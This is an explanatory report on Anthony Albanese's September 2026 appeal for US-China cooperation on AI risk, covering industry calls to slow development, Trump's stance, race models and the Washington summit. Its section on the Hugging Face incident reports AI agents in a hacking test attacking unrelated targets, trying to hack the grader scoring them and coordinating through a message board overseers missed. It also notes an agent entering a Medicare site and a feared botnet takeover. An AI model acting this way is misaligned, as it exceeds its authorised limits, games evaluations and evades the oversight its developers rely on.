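# Anthony Albanese's September 2026 appeal for US-China cooperation on AI risks

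## The situation in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called on the United States and China to cooperate on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He was speaking to the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's political program *Insiders* after talks in California with Apple's executive chairman, Tim Cook. World leaders were about to gather at the United Nations in New York. According to Business Standard's *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report of the interview, President Donald Trump was also about to host China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington, and had dismissed concerns about AI as a "hoax" that could let China catch up.

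Albanese leads the centre-left Labor Party and has been prime minister since May 2022. Australia has a defence alliance with the United States and exports more to China than to any other country, so its government has practical reasons to want the two to keep talking. Diplomats call countries such as Australia and Canada middle powers because they have diplomatic and economic influence but are less powerful than the United States or China. Albanese argued in the interview that middle powers had an important part to play in reducing the risks of AI.

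The gathering in New York was the UN General Assembly's general debate, the week of speeches that presidents and prime ministers give each September. They also use the days around their speeches for private meetings and joint declarations. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the Assembly, whose resolutions on subjects such as AI carry political weight but are not binding. The fifteen-member Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China each hold a veto there.

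### Who builds the most capable AI

American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, and the best-known Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Australia has no such company, so Albanese was asking other governments to act on an industry mostly outside his jurisdiction.

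The United States and China are developing AI differently. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) reports that American companies pursue the highest capabilities with cutting-edge chips and a fast-growing number of data centres, and mostly keep their models' designs secret. Chinese companies aim for wide adoption of cheaper, open-source models. US-led export restrictions bar China from buying the most advanced AI chips.

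The AI race is the competition between companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable AI first. Competition at one level makes restraint harder at the other. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to a rival, and a government that makes its companies slow down risks helping the other country. ABC News reported that Trump has repeatedly said the nation that leads on AI "wins".

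Much of the worry in September concerned AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing websites or running code, while a simple chatbot only returns text. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An agent that ignores its instructions for an hour before its developer shuts it down falls well short of that, but such episodes are the closest thing anyone has to evidence of loss of control. One happened in the summer of 2026.

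### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download AI models and data. While OpenAI was testing how well its models can hack, agents taking part in the test broke into Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, described what followed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), linking to an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. By his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring its performance.

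The blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, pointed to a failure of supervision behind the attack. For months OpenAI had been training models with access to what amounted to a shared message board, and it discovered this only after the hack.

The incident injured nobody, and Amodei concedes that the economic damage was minimal. It affected the debate because the case for worrying about loss of control had previously rested largely on argument and laboratory experiments. Here agents had attacked an outside company, and the developer best placed to observe them had overlooked how they communicated. Amodei feared that a swarm with the same disposition and greater ability could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) within 6 to 12 months, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This was a worry, not a measurement, and it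 relies on his belief that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it now helps to build the next generation of AI, a process engineers call recursive self-improvement.

Amodei had a commercial interest in a rival's embarrassment, which is a reason to read his account with some care. But he also wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. By mid-September, OpenAI had acknowledged six more examples of "concerning" behaviour by its models (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). In Australia, an AI agent got into a website of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

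### What the executives asked for

Calls for caution had been growing inside the AI companies since July. In a letter that Reece (2026) quoted on 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories asked for preparations for a possible slowdown, writing that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in a passage that Sloan (2026) reproduced in *Pacing consensus* on 6 September. He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

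Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) begins its account of that week with Coxon's post, which drew 172 million views.

These texts contain two separate requests, which much of the news coverage merged. One is to slow down, which means increasing the capabilities of models less quickly than a company could. The other is to add safeguards by introducing tests, outside inspectors or incident reports, all of which a company can adopt while developing at full speed.

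Amodei asked for both in the essay he published on Saturday 12 September. His central demand is that companies slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. He adds that "pacing" does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. A pause made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that now even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on alignment.

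His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, from a body such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The team checks safety practices, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei's precedent is the banking industry, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
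3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The evaluators are a safeguard that Anthropic committed to immediately, without waiting for others. The limits on speed are among the parts of the plan that depend on competitors and governments, and Amodei acknowledged that some steps might be much harder to achieve than others.

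The part of the plan most relevant to Albanese's later remarks concerns China. Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", a line ABC News quoted. But he also wrote that in any slowdown among democracies, American companies could slow only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. To protect that lead, he wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and tighten security at the AI companies. In November, Amodei (2026) summarised the plan's third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as pursuing coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls".

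Amodei's clearest proposal for joint work with China against the most acute dangers concerned biological weapons. In a CBS News interview after the essay, which Shultz criticised as a grudging concession, he said that the US and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make such weapons. He took the idea of a ban to the UN Security Council on 23 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). The treaty would prohibit one misuse, and it probably looked attainable because neither country would have to slow its AI development to comply.

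Within two days, China's foreign ministry responded to the essay by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The essay's reasoning was also criticized in the West. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but objected that Amodei never established what a lead in AI consists of. One country may have the better model for mathematics while the other uses more AI in factories, and a lead on a benchmark can vanish with the next release. This objection matters for the plan because a slowdown "limited by the lead" has no definite length without a way to measure the lead.

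Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied the same day. In a post quoted in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026), he agreed with Amodei, said that the subject had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. Altman thus endorsed the argument for slowing down in general terms, but his only specific promise was about a safeguard. Musk endorsed the essay without qualification, writing "Dario is right", but made no commitment for xAI.

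Murphy's (2026) article was headlined *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. The summary from the Australian broadcaster SBS News was more careful, saying that Altman and Musk backed "elements" of the proposal. *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (Business Times, 2026) said it was unclear how far the leading companies would go in imposing new limits or safety checks.

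Bloomberg reported that Albanese had just met Cook, Apple's chairman, and that Cook was expected at the White House dinner for Xi. The report attributed no view on Amodei's plan to Cook, and the meeting alone is not evidence that he supports a slowdown.

The industry was also divided. At a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, Amodei repeated his call and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued against it, telling developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which quoted the Guardian. Both men had commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips used in the AI race, and Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was then winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf welcomed the warning about commercial pressure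 and concluded from it that the industry should not regulate itself. On that view, the decision belongs to governments, and Albanese addressed his appeal to them.

### Timeline, 10 to 25 September 2026

Eastern Australia was 14 hours ahead of New York in September, so anything after 10 a.m. in New York fell on the next day in Canberra. The entries for the UN week follow the day-by-day account in Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. The date of the Trump–Xi summit comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published the same day.

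| Date in New York | Date in eastern Australia | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Night of 12–13 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; Altman and Musk voice agreement. |
| 14 September | 14 September | China's foreign ministry criticises the essay. |
| 15 September | 16 September | Amodei and Huang disagree in San Francisco about slowing AI development. |
| 19 September, evening | 20 September, morning | *Insiders* broadcasts its interview with Albanese. On the same Saturday in the United States, Trump says he will name an "AI czar". |
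| 21 September | 21–22 September | A UN-backed scientific panel on AI warns that safeguards are "unravelling", after the Hugging Face hack. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopt a declaration that AI must stay under human control. |
| 22 September | 22–23 September | UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to leaders; Trump rejects any international scheme to govern AI. |
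| 23 September | 23–24 September | Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, brief the UN Security Council. |
| 24 September | 24–25 September | Trump and Xi hold their summit in Washington. |

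## What Albanese said in the interview

*Insiders* presenter David Speers interviewed Albanese at Apple Park, Apple's headquarters in Cupertino, California. Albanese also took questions from reporters during the visit, and some news coverage mixed those answers with his remarks in the interview. He had gone to Apple mainly to talk about children and social media, and he approached AI much as he approached that issue.

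### The meeting with Cook

Cook and other executives met Albanese behind closed doors for an hour, according to a report by the news agency AAP in The Queenslander, *‘Proud moment’: what tech giants told PM on social ban* (2026). Cook and Albanese had spoken by phone in June, after Apple introduced new child safety features. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, had inspired some of these features. Apple demonstrated child accounts that let parents limit which apps and websites a child can use, and when. Albanese told Cook about his next reforms, including a right for users to opt out of feeds chosen by an algorithm.

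Afterwards Albanese called it a "proud moment" that the head of such a company had recognised Australia's leadership. The technology press covered this part of the visit, including AppleInsider in *Australia's Prime Minister says Tim Cook backs the country's social media curbs* (2026). The headline rightly attributes the claim to Albanese, who told reporters of Cook's praise.

A second AAP report, The Queenslander's *Albanese to advocate AI slowdown calls to Trump at UN* (2026), says Albanese told Cook he hoped countries would agree on AI regulation at the UN, but it gives no reply from Cook. Times of Oman's *Australian PM Albanese seeks Big Tech support for internet safety, AI regulation* (2026) treats internet safety and AI regulation as a single campaign.

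Albanese drew a general lesson from the visit, saying in a statement that "when we draw a line in the sand, tech companies will step up" (quoted in *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*, Information Age, Australian Computer Society, 2026). He told reporters that companies must work through such problems together, and that governments must ensure companies meet their social responsibilities, because that is how companies earn a "social licence" (the public acceptance a business needs besides legal permits).

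The lesson is harder to apply to frontier AI. Australia can decide who may hold a social media account there, and parental controls have little effect on Apple's business. But a rule on how OpenAI trains or tests a model would affect the company's main product, and OpenAI does that work largely outside Australia. Albanese's scheme for AI allowed for this by going beyond national law.

### Three levels of action

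In the interview, Albanese described action at three levels: safeguards and transparency from companies, rules from national governments, and protocols between countries. He gave reporters much the same outline.

Albanese said companies must have "mechanisms" in place and "need to assure the public that those mechanisms are in place". These are separate demands, because a company can have good safeguards and keep them secret, or advertise safeguards that work badly. He did not say in these remarks who should check the safeguards. A company could try to reassure the public by publishing its own test results or by admitting outside evaluators of the kind Amodei had proposed a week earlier. Outside evaluators would give the public much better grounds for confidence, because the company would no longer be the only judge of its own work.

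Nation states would reinforce the companies' efforts with their own action. For Australia, this meant the national AI standards that Albanese had announced in July and planned to legislate later in the year. The only requirement AAP mentioned was that data centres run on renewable energy, which is unrelated to whether people can control a frontier model.

His wording was least specific at the international level. He wanted countries to discuss "what the global framework is for the rollout of AI", since the technology was moving very quickly. He probably had no particular framework in mind, since he didn't name one. "Rollout" is also narrower than "development", since it usually refers to releasing a product and spreading its use. Amodei was worried about what happens before release, while a company is training a model and using it internally, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were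 taking part in a test. Albanese's quoted remarks don't mention that stage, but one word in a spoken answer is weak evidence that he meant to leave it out.

### How he described the danger

Speers asked whether the risk from AI was existential, meaning that it could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Albanese called it "a very big deal", which expressed concern without taking a position on human extinction, a question on which AI researchers disagree. His answer also fit his broader message that governments had to balance the benefits of AI against the need to rein it in.

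His most repeated line on the danger was that "humans remain in control". This bears on the difference between misuse and loss of control, which matters for any agreement because the remedies only partly overlap. Misuse is when a person uses AI to do harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into a bank, whereas in a loss of control the harm comes from the AI system itself. A developer can ​counter misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and watching for suspicious customers, but neither measure helps much if the model pursues a harmful course that no customer requested. To guard against that, developers need to test how a model behaves when it has the chance to disobey, and to keep a reliable way to shut it down.

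Albanese's line seems to refer to loss of control over AI, but it is broad enough to cover more ordinary measures, such as requiring a person to approve a computer's recommendation. Governments with quite different policies can therefore repeat it, which makes it useful in a declaration but a poor guide to what a government would require of a developer.

### The United States, China and Trump

Albanese called for the United States and China to cooperate, as Amodei had in his essay. "They're the big two giants here and so we want to see cooperation," he said in the interview, as Business Standard reported. He based his argument on the two countries' size, since rules that leave either one out would miss much of the most advanced AI work.

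Albanese did not say in that remark what the United States and China should cooperate on. They could exchange information about accidents, agree on tests, ban particular uses or limit the pace of development, and some of these would require much larger concessions from each side than others. Amodei had attached conditions, above all that the United States keep its advanced chips from China. In his quoted remarks, Albanese neither repeated those conditions nor objected to them, and he did not offer Australia as a host or go-between.

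Albanese said that Trump would of course serve American interests, but that everyone also needed to act "in the interests of humanity". This treated pursuing the national interest as normal for a president and applied the call to serve humanity to everyone, including Australia and China, so Albanese could disagree with Trump's approach without accusing him of anything. In the passages Bloomberg quoted, he did not address Trump's description of AI worries as a "hoax".

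In New York the next day, he told reporters that he had "a very positive and constructive relationship" with Trump and would argue for AI safeguards "privately, the same as I will publicly". He had reason to be polite because he had other business with Trump. The two had discussed American tariffs on Australia and the war with Iran by phone in August, and Albanese now wanted to press for de-escalation of the war, which had driven up oil prices. Neither side had yet confirmed a formal meeting, so his one likely opportunity was a reception that Trump was hosting for leaders.

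### What he did not ask for

The Queenslander ran AAP's report of those New York remarks under a headline about "AI slowdown calls", but Albanese's words in the report do not support that headline. He said "there needs to be appropriate safeguards put in place", and the article's opening sentence describes a case for more guardrails. The article also mentions that Altman and Amodei were calling for a slowdown at the same time, which may explain why the word is in the headline.

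Safeguards and a slowdown are easy to confuse because Trump had answered calls for both with the same argument, that caution would let China catch up. Safeguards need not slow a company down, although a strict enough test could do so by delaying a release. Albanese did not indicate how strict he wanted the tests to be. His position had not changed two days later, after Trump urged faster development in his UN speech. According to AAP News' *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip*, Albanese would keep pressing countries to put up guardrails.

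In the published quotations, Albanese also does not name an institution to write or enforce international rules, or a date by which the United States and China should agree. The closest he came to a timetable was telling reporters at Apple that "some statements this week" would emerge from nations that saw the need to work together. He signed one of those statements himself, the leaders' statement of 21 September.

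While calling for AI safeguards, Albanese was also trying to attract AI business to Australia. AAP reported that he had left open the possibility of a copyright system in which creators could opt out of having their work used to train AI. The Turkish agency Anadolu wrote that he had not ruled out changing copyright law to bring in AI investment, in a report Sabah carried as *Avustralya’dan ABD ve Çin’e yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026) ("Australia's AI call to the US and China"). The two reports probably describe the same policy, since an opt-out system lets developers use a work unless its creator objects, which is easier for them than asking permission first.

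### The nuclear treaty

The reports differ most over the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons and provides for inspections of civilian nuclear material. Anadolu reported that Albanese had called on the United States and China to work on a similar framework for AI. Two days later, Information Age went slightly further, reporting that he had called on them to "agree to a global pact on AI", similar to the NPT, with rules to ensure that humans "remain in control". Bloomberg's report and the two AAP reports from 20 and 21 September do not mention the treaty.

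Albanese evidently mentioned the treaty, since both publications reported it, but it is much less certain that he proposed an equivalent. Neither publication quotes him on the treaty, although both quote him on other points. Information Age's sentence about the treaty quotes only the words "remain in control". In AAP's account of his remarks to reporters, he used those words just after asking for a "discussion" about a global framework. The magazine may therefore have combined a general wish for rules with a historical comparison and reported a firmer proposal than he made.

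Albanese most likely cited the NPT as a precedent, to show that rival powers can agree on limits to a dangerous technology, and was not proposing a new treaty. He did not say what an AI treaty would prohibit, who would inspect, or which states would join. Bloomberg would also probably have led with the proposal if an American ally had called for a new arms control treaty days before Xi's visit to Washington.

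| Report | Main subject | Treatment of the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| The Queenslander (AAP), 20 September | Apple's praise for Australia's social media ban | No mention |
| Business Standard (Bloomberg), 20 September | Acting for humanity; the role of middle powers | No mention |
| Sabah (Anadolu), 20 September | An appeal to the United States and China | The two should work on a similar framework |
| Information Age, 22 September | Australia's support for the leaders' statement | The two should agree to a similar pact |

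Anadolu's report could also mislead readers about China's reaction. It ends with a complaint about fearmongering that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had made days earlier in response to Amodei's essay, not to Albanese.

### The remarks in Chinese

Within hours of the broadcast, the news portal ifeng (凤凰网) carried a Chinese version, *澳大利亚总理：希望中美开展合作* (2026), which the Shanghai outlet Guancha had based on Bloomberg's report. The headline, which translates as "Australian prime minister: hopes China and the US will cooperate", doesn't mention AI, so anyone who read only the headline would have seen an American ally asking for better relations in general.

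The translation is otherwise fairly faithful. It includes the point about middle powers, the debate in American companies over slowing down, and Trump's dismissal of the risks as a hoax. It omits Xi's coming visit to Washington and, like the Bloomberg report, does not mention the nuclear treaty. It also slightly changes Albanese's reference to "the interests of humanity", so that he asks everyone to act in the common interests of all humankind, which is closer to the language Chinese diplomats use.

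## How the United States and China responded

Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have answered Albanese by name. Over the next two months, though, both made clear their views on the cooperation he wanted, starting with remarks by Trump, in speeches, statements after two summits and an American minister's television interview.

### Trump's speech at the United Nations

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September, less than three days after *Insiders* broadcast the interview, that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, reported that Trump also refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" and argued that whoever masters the technology first wins. Trump promised that the United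 States would win, according to Revell (2026), in *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*.

Trump compared AI's critics to climate campaigners, saying they were "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Kovac points out that Trump's description of climate change as a hoax is false. Even if climate change were a hoax, the comparison would be weak, because a bad forecast about one danger is no evidence about another. The heads of AI companies had also issued some of September's most prominent warnings.

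News coverage that week often attached the word "hoax" to Trump's view of AI. AAP News reports it as an earlier remark, along with his claim that limiting AI would make America cede ground to China. In Kovac's account of the UN speech, Trump used the word for climate change. He said in the speech that AI was "actually amazing, but we have to be careful". He firmly rejected international control but did not deny that AI carries some danger.

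Trump also wanted to rename the technology "super intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. A few days earlier he had asked his social media followers to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reported that American government documents would adopt the new name, and on 29 September Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use it. This causes some confusion, because researchers use "superintelligence" for a possible future system that far outperforms people at almost everything. In American statements after September, "SI" means AI, including the kinds already in use.

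Albanese listened to the speech in the hall with his foreign minister, Penny Wong. Afterwards he denied that it had weakened the efforts of Australia and other countries. "We have put forward a strong position," he told reporters, according to AAP News, and repeated that humans must be in control. He welcomed the coming Trump-Xi meeting and said he would "wait and see" what it produced. At a UN event on protecting children that day, he named "the loss of control of AI systems themselves" as one of the technology's potential risks, which was more specific than his quoted answers in the *Insiders* interview.

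According to The Queenslander's *Albanese at odds with Trump on calls to slow down AI* (2026), Albanese was due to see Trump at a gala dinner for visiting leaders that evening. It is unclear whether they talked about AI there.

### Testing the race argument

Trump's central argument is that China will catch up if the United States slows down. This is a reasonable objection to slowing down alone, but Albanese had asked the two countries to cooperate. The objection applies to cooperation only if China would break an agreement, or if the United States would do better by racing even if China kept it. A simple game shows when each of these conditions matters.

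Suppose that two countries each choose to race or to restrain themselves, where restraint means taking the time to make each generation of AI safe before building the next. Three quantities decide the outcome:

- *G* is the gain from getting ahead while the other side holds back.
- *F* is the loss from falling behind while the other side races.
- *d* is the expected cost of the extra accidents that one racing country causes (their probability multiplied by the harm). Both countries bear this cost, because a serious AI accident would not stop at a border.

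If the other side restrains itself, racing brings *G* − *d* and restraint brings 0, so racing is better when *G* is larger than *d*. If the other side races, racing brings −2*d* and restraint brings −*F* − *d*, so racing is better when *F* is larger than *d*. The table gives one country's results with *G* = 3 and *F* = 6, which are illustrative values rather than estimates.

| Own choice | Other side's choice | Result | If *d* = 2 | If *d* = 4 |
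|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Restrain | *G* − *d* | 1 | −1 |
| Restrain | Race | −*F* − *d* | −8 | −10 |
| Race | Race | −2*d* | −4 | −8 |

With *d* = 2, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. It gives a country 1 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −4 instead of −8 if the other races. Both countries therefore race and get −4 each, when they could have had 0 by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would gain by breaking a promise to hold back, so an agreement would need penalties and some form of verification.

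With *d* = 4, a country does better to restrain itself if it expects the other side to do the same (0 against −1), and to race if it expects the other side to race (−8 against −10). This is an assurance game, in which neither side wants to break a bargain that the other is keeping. Talks are much more useful here, because the main obstacle is fear of what the other side will do. If *d* rose above 6, restraint would be best even if the other side raced.

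The disagreement over China is therefore partly a disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax puts *d* close to zero, which makes racing the obvious choice. People who expect loss of control put *d* much higher, and can favour restraint without trusting China any more than Trump does. Evidence such as the Hugging Face incident could also change a government's best choice by raising its estimate of *d*.

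The game leaves out, among other things, that governments do not fully control their companies and that governments choose repeatedly, so each can punish the other for racing. Repetition can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma if each side can see what the other is doing and cares enough about the future. The game also treats the two countries as equals, although one has a lead.

### What a lead is worth

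*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first transformative AI, and it accounts for one team's lead over the others. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (certain disaster) and 1 (no risk). Precautions take time, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's *s* is the probability that everyone avoids disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team likes a rival's safe victory as much as its own, to 1, where it thinks that victory is as bad as a disaster.

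Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff from overtaking. Its expected payoff from staying behind is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore does better by overtaking when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so a leader who wants to stay in front can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e*. This limit rises with the size of the lead and falls as enmity increases.

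This supports part of Trump's argument, since a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. But the lead reduces the risk only if the country uses that time to take precautions. Amodei proposed roughly this when he wrote that American companies could slow down by as much as their lead over China, whereas Trump wanted to keep the lead and keep accelerating.

The American lead was also shrinking, by one measure. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted in China Daily's *US urged to collaborate more in the field of AI* (2026) said top Chinese models scored about 3 per cent below their American rivals after a DeepSeek release in September, compared with 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. A benchmark gap is a poor substitute for Δ, for the reasons Bauschard gave in his criticism of Amodei. If the trend is real, however, the model implies that waiting makes caution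 harder for the United States, and that reducing enmity becomes more valuable as the lead disappears.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team unsure of its position has less reason to cut its precautions to the minimum that will win. This finding concerns information about capabilities, not precautions, so it is not necessarily an argument against the transparency that Albanese wanted from AI companies. Evidence that a rival is taking precautions can reassure a competitor that would otherwise race.

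### Reducing risk without slowing down

In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), which the University of Technology Sydney republished from *The Diplomat*, Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the two countries can also lower the risk while they continue to race. They accept that the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma and do not expect either to slow down. In their view, the United States can benefit from cooperation on safety without trusting China, sharing frontier models with it or slowing its own work. Both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before the damage spreads through other countries, shared software and supply chains.

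In the game, such measures reduce *d*. If both countries are going to race anyway, cutting *d* from 4 to 2 improves each side's result from −8 to −4. However, a lower *d* also makes racing more attractive, and with these numbers it would turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. That would be a serious objection if mutual restraint were achievable, but after Trump's speech it plainly wasn't, so the narrower kind of cooperation looked like the better option.

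Even incident reporting has an incentive problem, as Zhang and Du acknowledge. Reporting a failure makes everyone safer, but whoever reports it bears the burden and may reveal a weakness to attackers. Each country would like to receive reports without sending any. An agreement therefore needs to specify in advance what each country must disclose, which the Washington summit did not do.

### The Washington summit

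Preparations for talks on AI were under way before Albanese's interview. On 17 September ABC News reported that AI governance would probably be on the agenda when Trump met Xi. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but also unnecessary. She said it would be enough for the two leaders to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two governments should build up a dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

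US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on a channel for AI incidents when he met Chinese officials on the weekend before the summit, the same weekend as the interview. The talks were mainly about trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", standard diplomatic language for talks that include disagreement. By the early hours of 21 September in Europe, Euronews had published *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026).

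Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. At the White House he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They nevertheless agreed on two things:

- a dialogue in which officials discuss the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November
- a communication channel through which the governments can contact each other about AI incidents.

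ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' separate announcements of the forum, which are nearly identical except for its name. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House had also announced that the two sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), from China's official news agency, Xinhua, kept to "artificial intelligence". Since the governments differed even on the forum's name, their accounts of harder subjects are likely to differ too.

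The incident channel, which some commentators compared to the Cold War "red telephone", is the more practical of the two. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese company instead, Chinese officials would have seen an attack coming from American computers, with no easy way to tell an accident from espionage. A quick call from Washington could have stopped them from retaliating, but only if they believed it. Washington would have needed to supply some technical evidence, because a government caught spying would also have reason to call the intrusion an accident.

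China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), published on the day Trump received Xi at the White House, includes the views of two researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing on what a working channel would require. Sun Chenghao wanted the governments to name the responsible departments, specify which incidents require notification, and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts. His colleague Zhou Bo asked for clear conditions under which one side should contact the other.

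The announcements met few of these requirements. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that almost two months later the public still did not know who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

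Bessent expected a broader dialogue that would also cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions, EconoTimes reported. Such checks would be close to the safeguards Albanese had in mind. But China's public summary mentioned neither pre-release checks nor human authority.

The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Separately from the AI channel, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship more durable than the friendship between two leaders. Those contacts count in the channel's favour because officials can add procedures later, but a channel without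 procedures is of little use in an emergency.

Trump then showed that he would accept safeguards that American companies adopted voluntarily, so his objection at the UN was mainly to other countries having a say. On 29 September, executives of major AI companies met him at the White House and signed a voluntary accord calling for stronger internal controls and reviews of AI models, China Daily reported. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States in the lead.

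### The Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, in southern China. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, an honour he had not given any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that they would never have a problem while both remained in charge, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

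Trump and Xi were further apart on AI. In September, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi also urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

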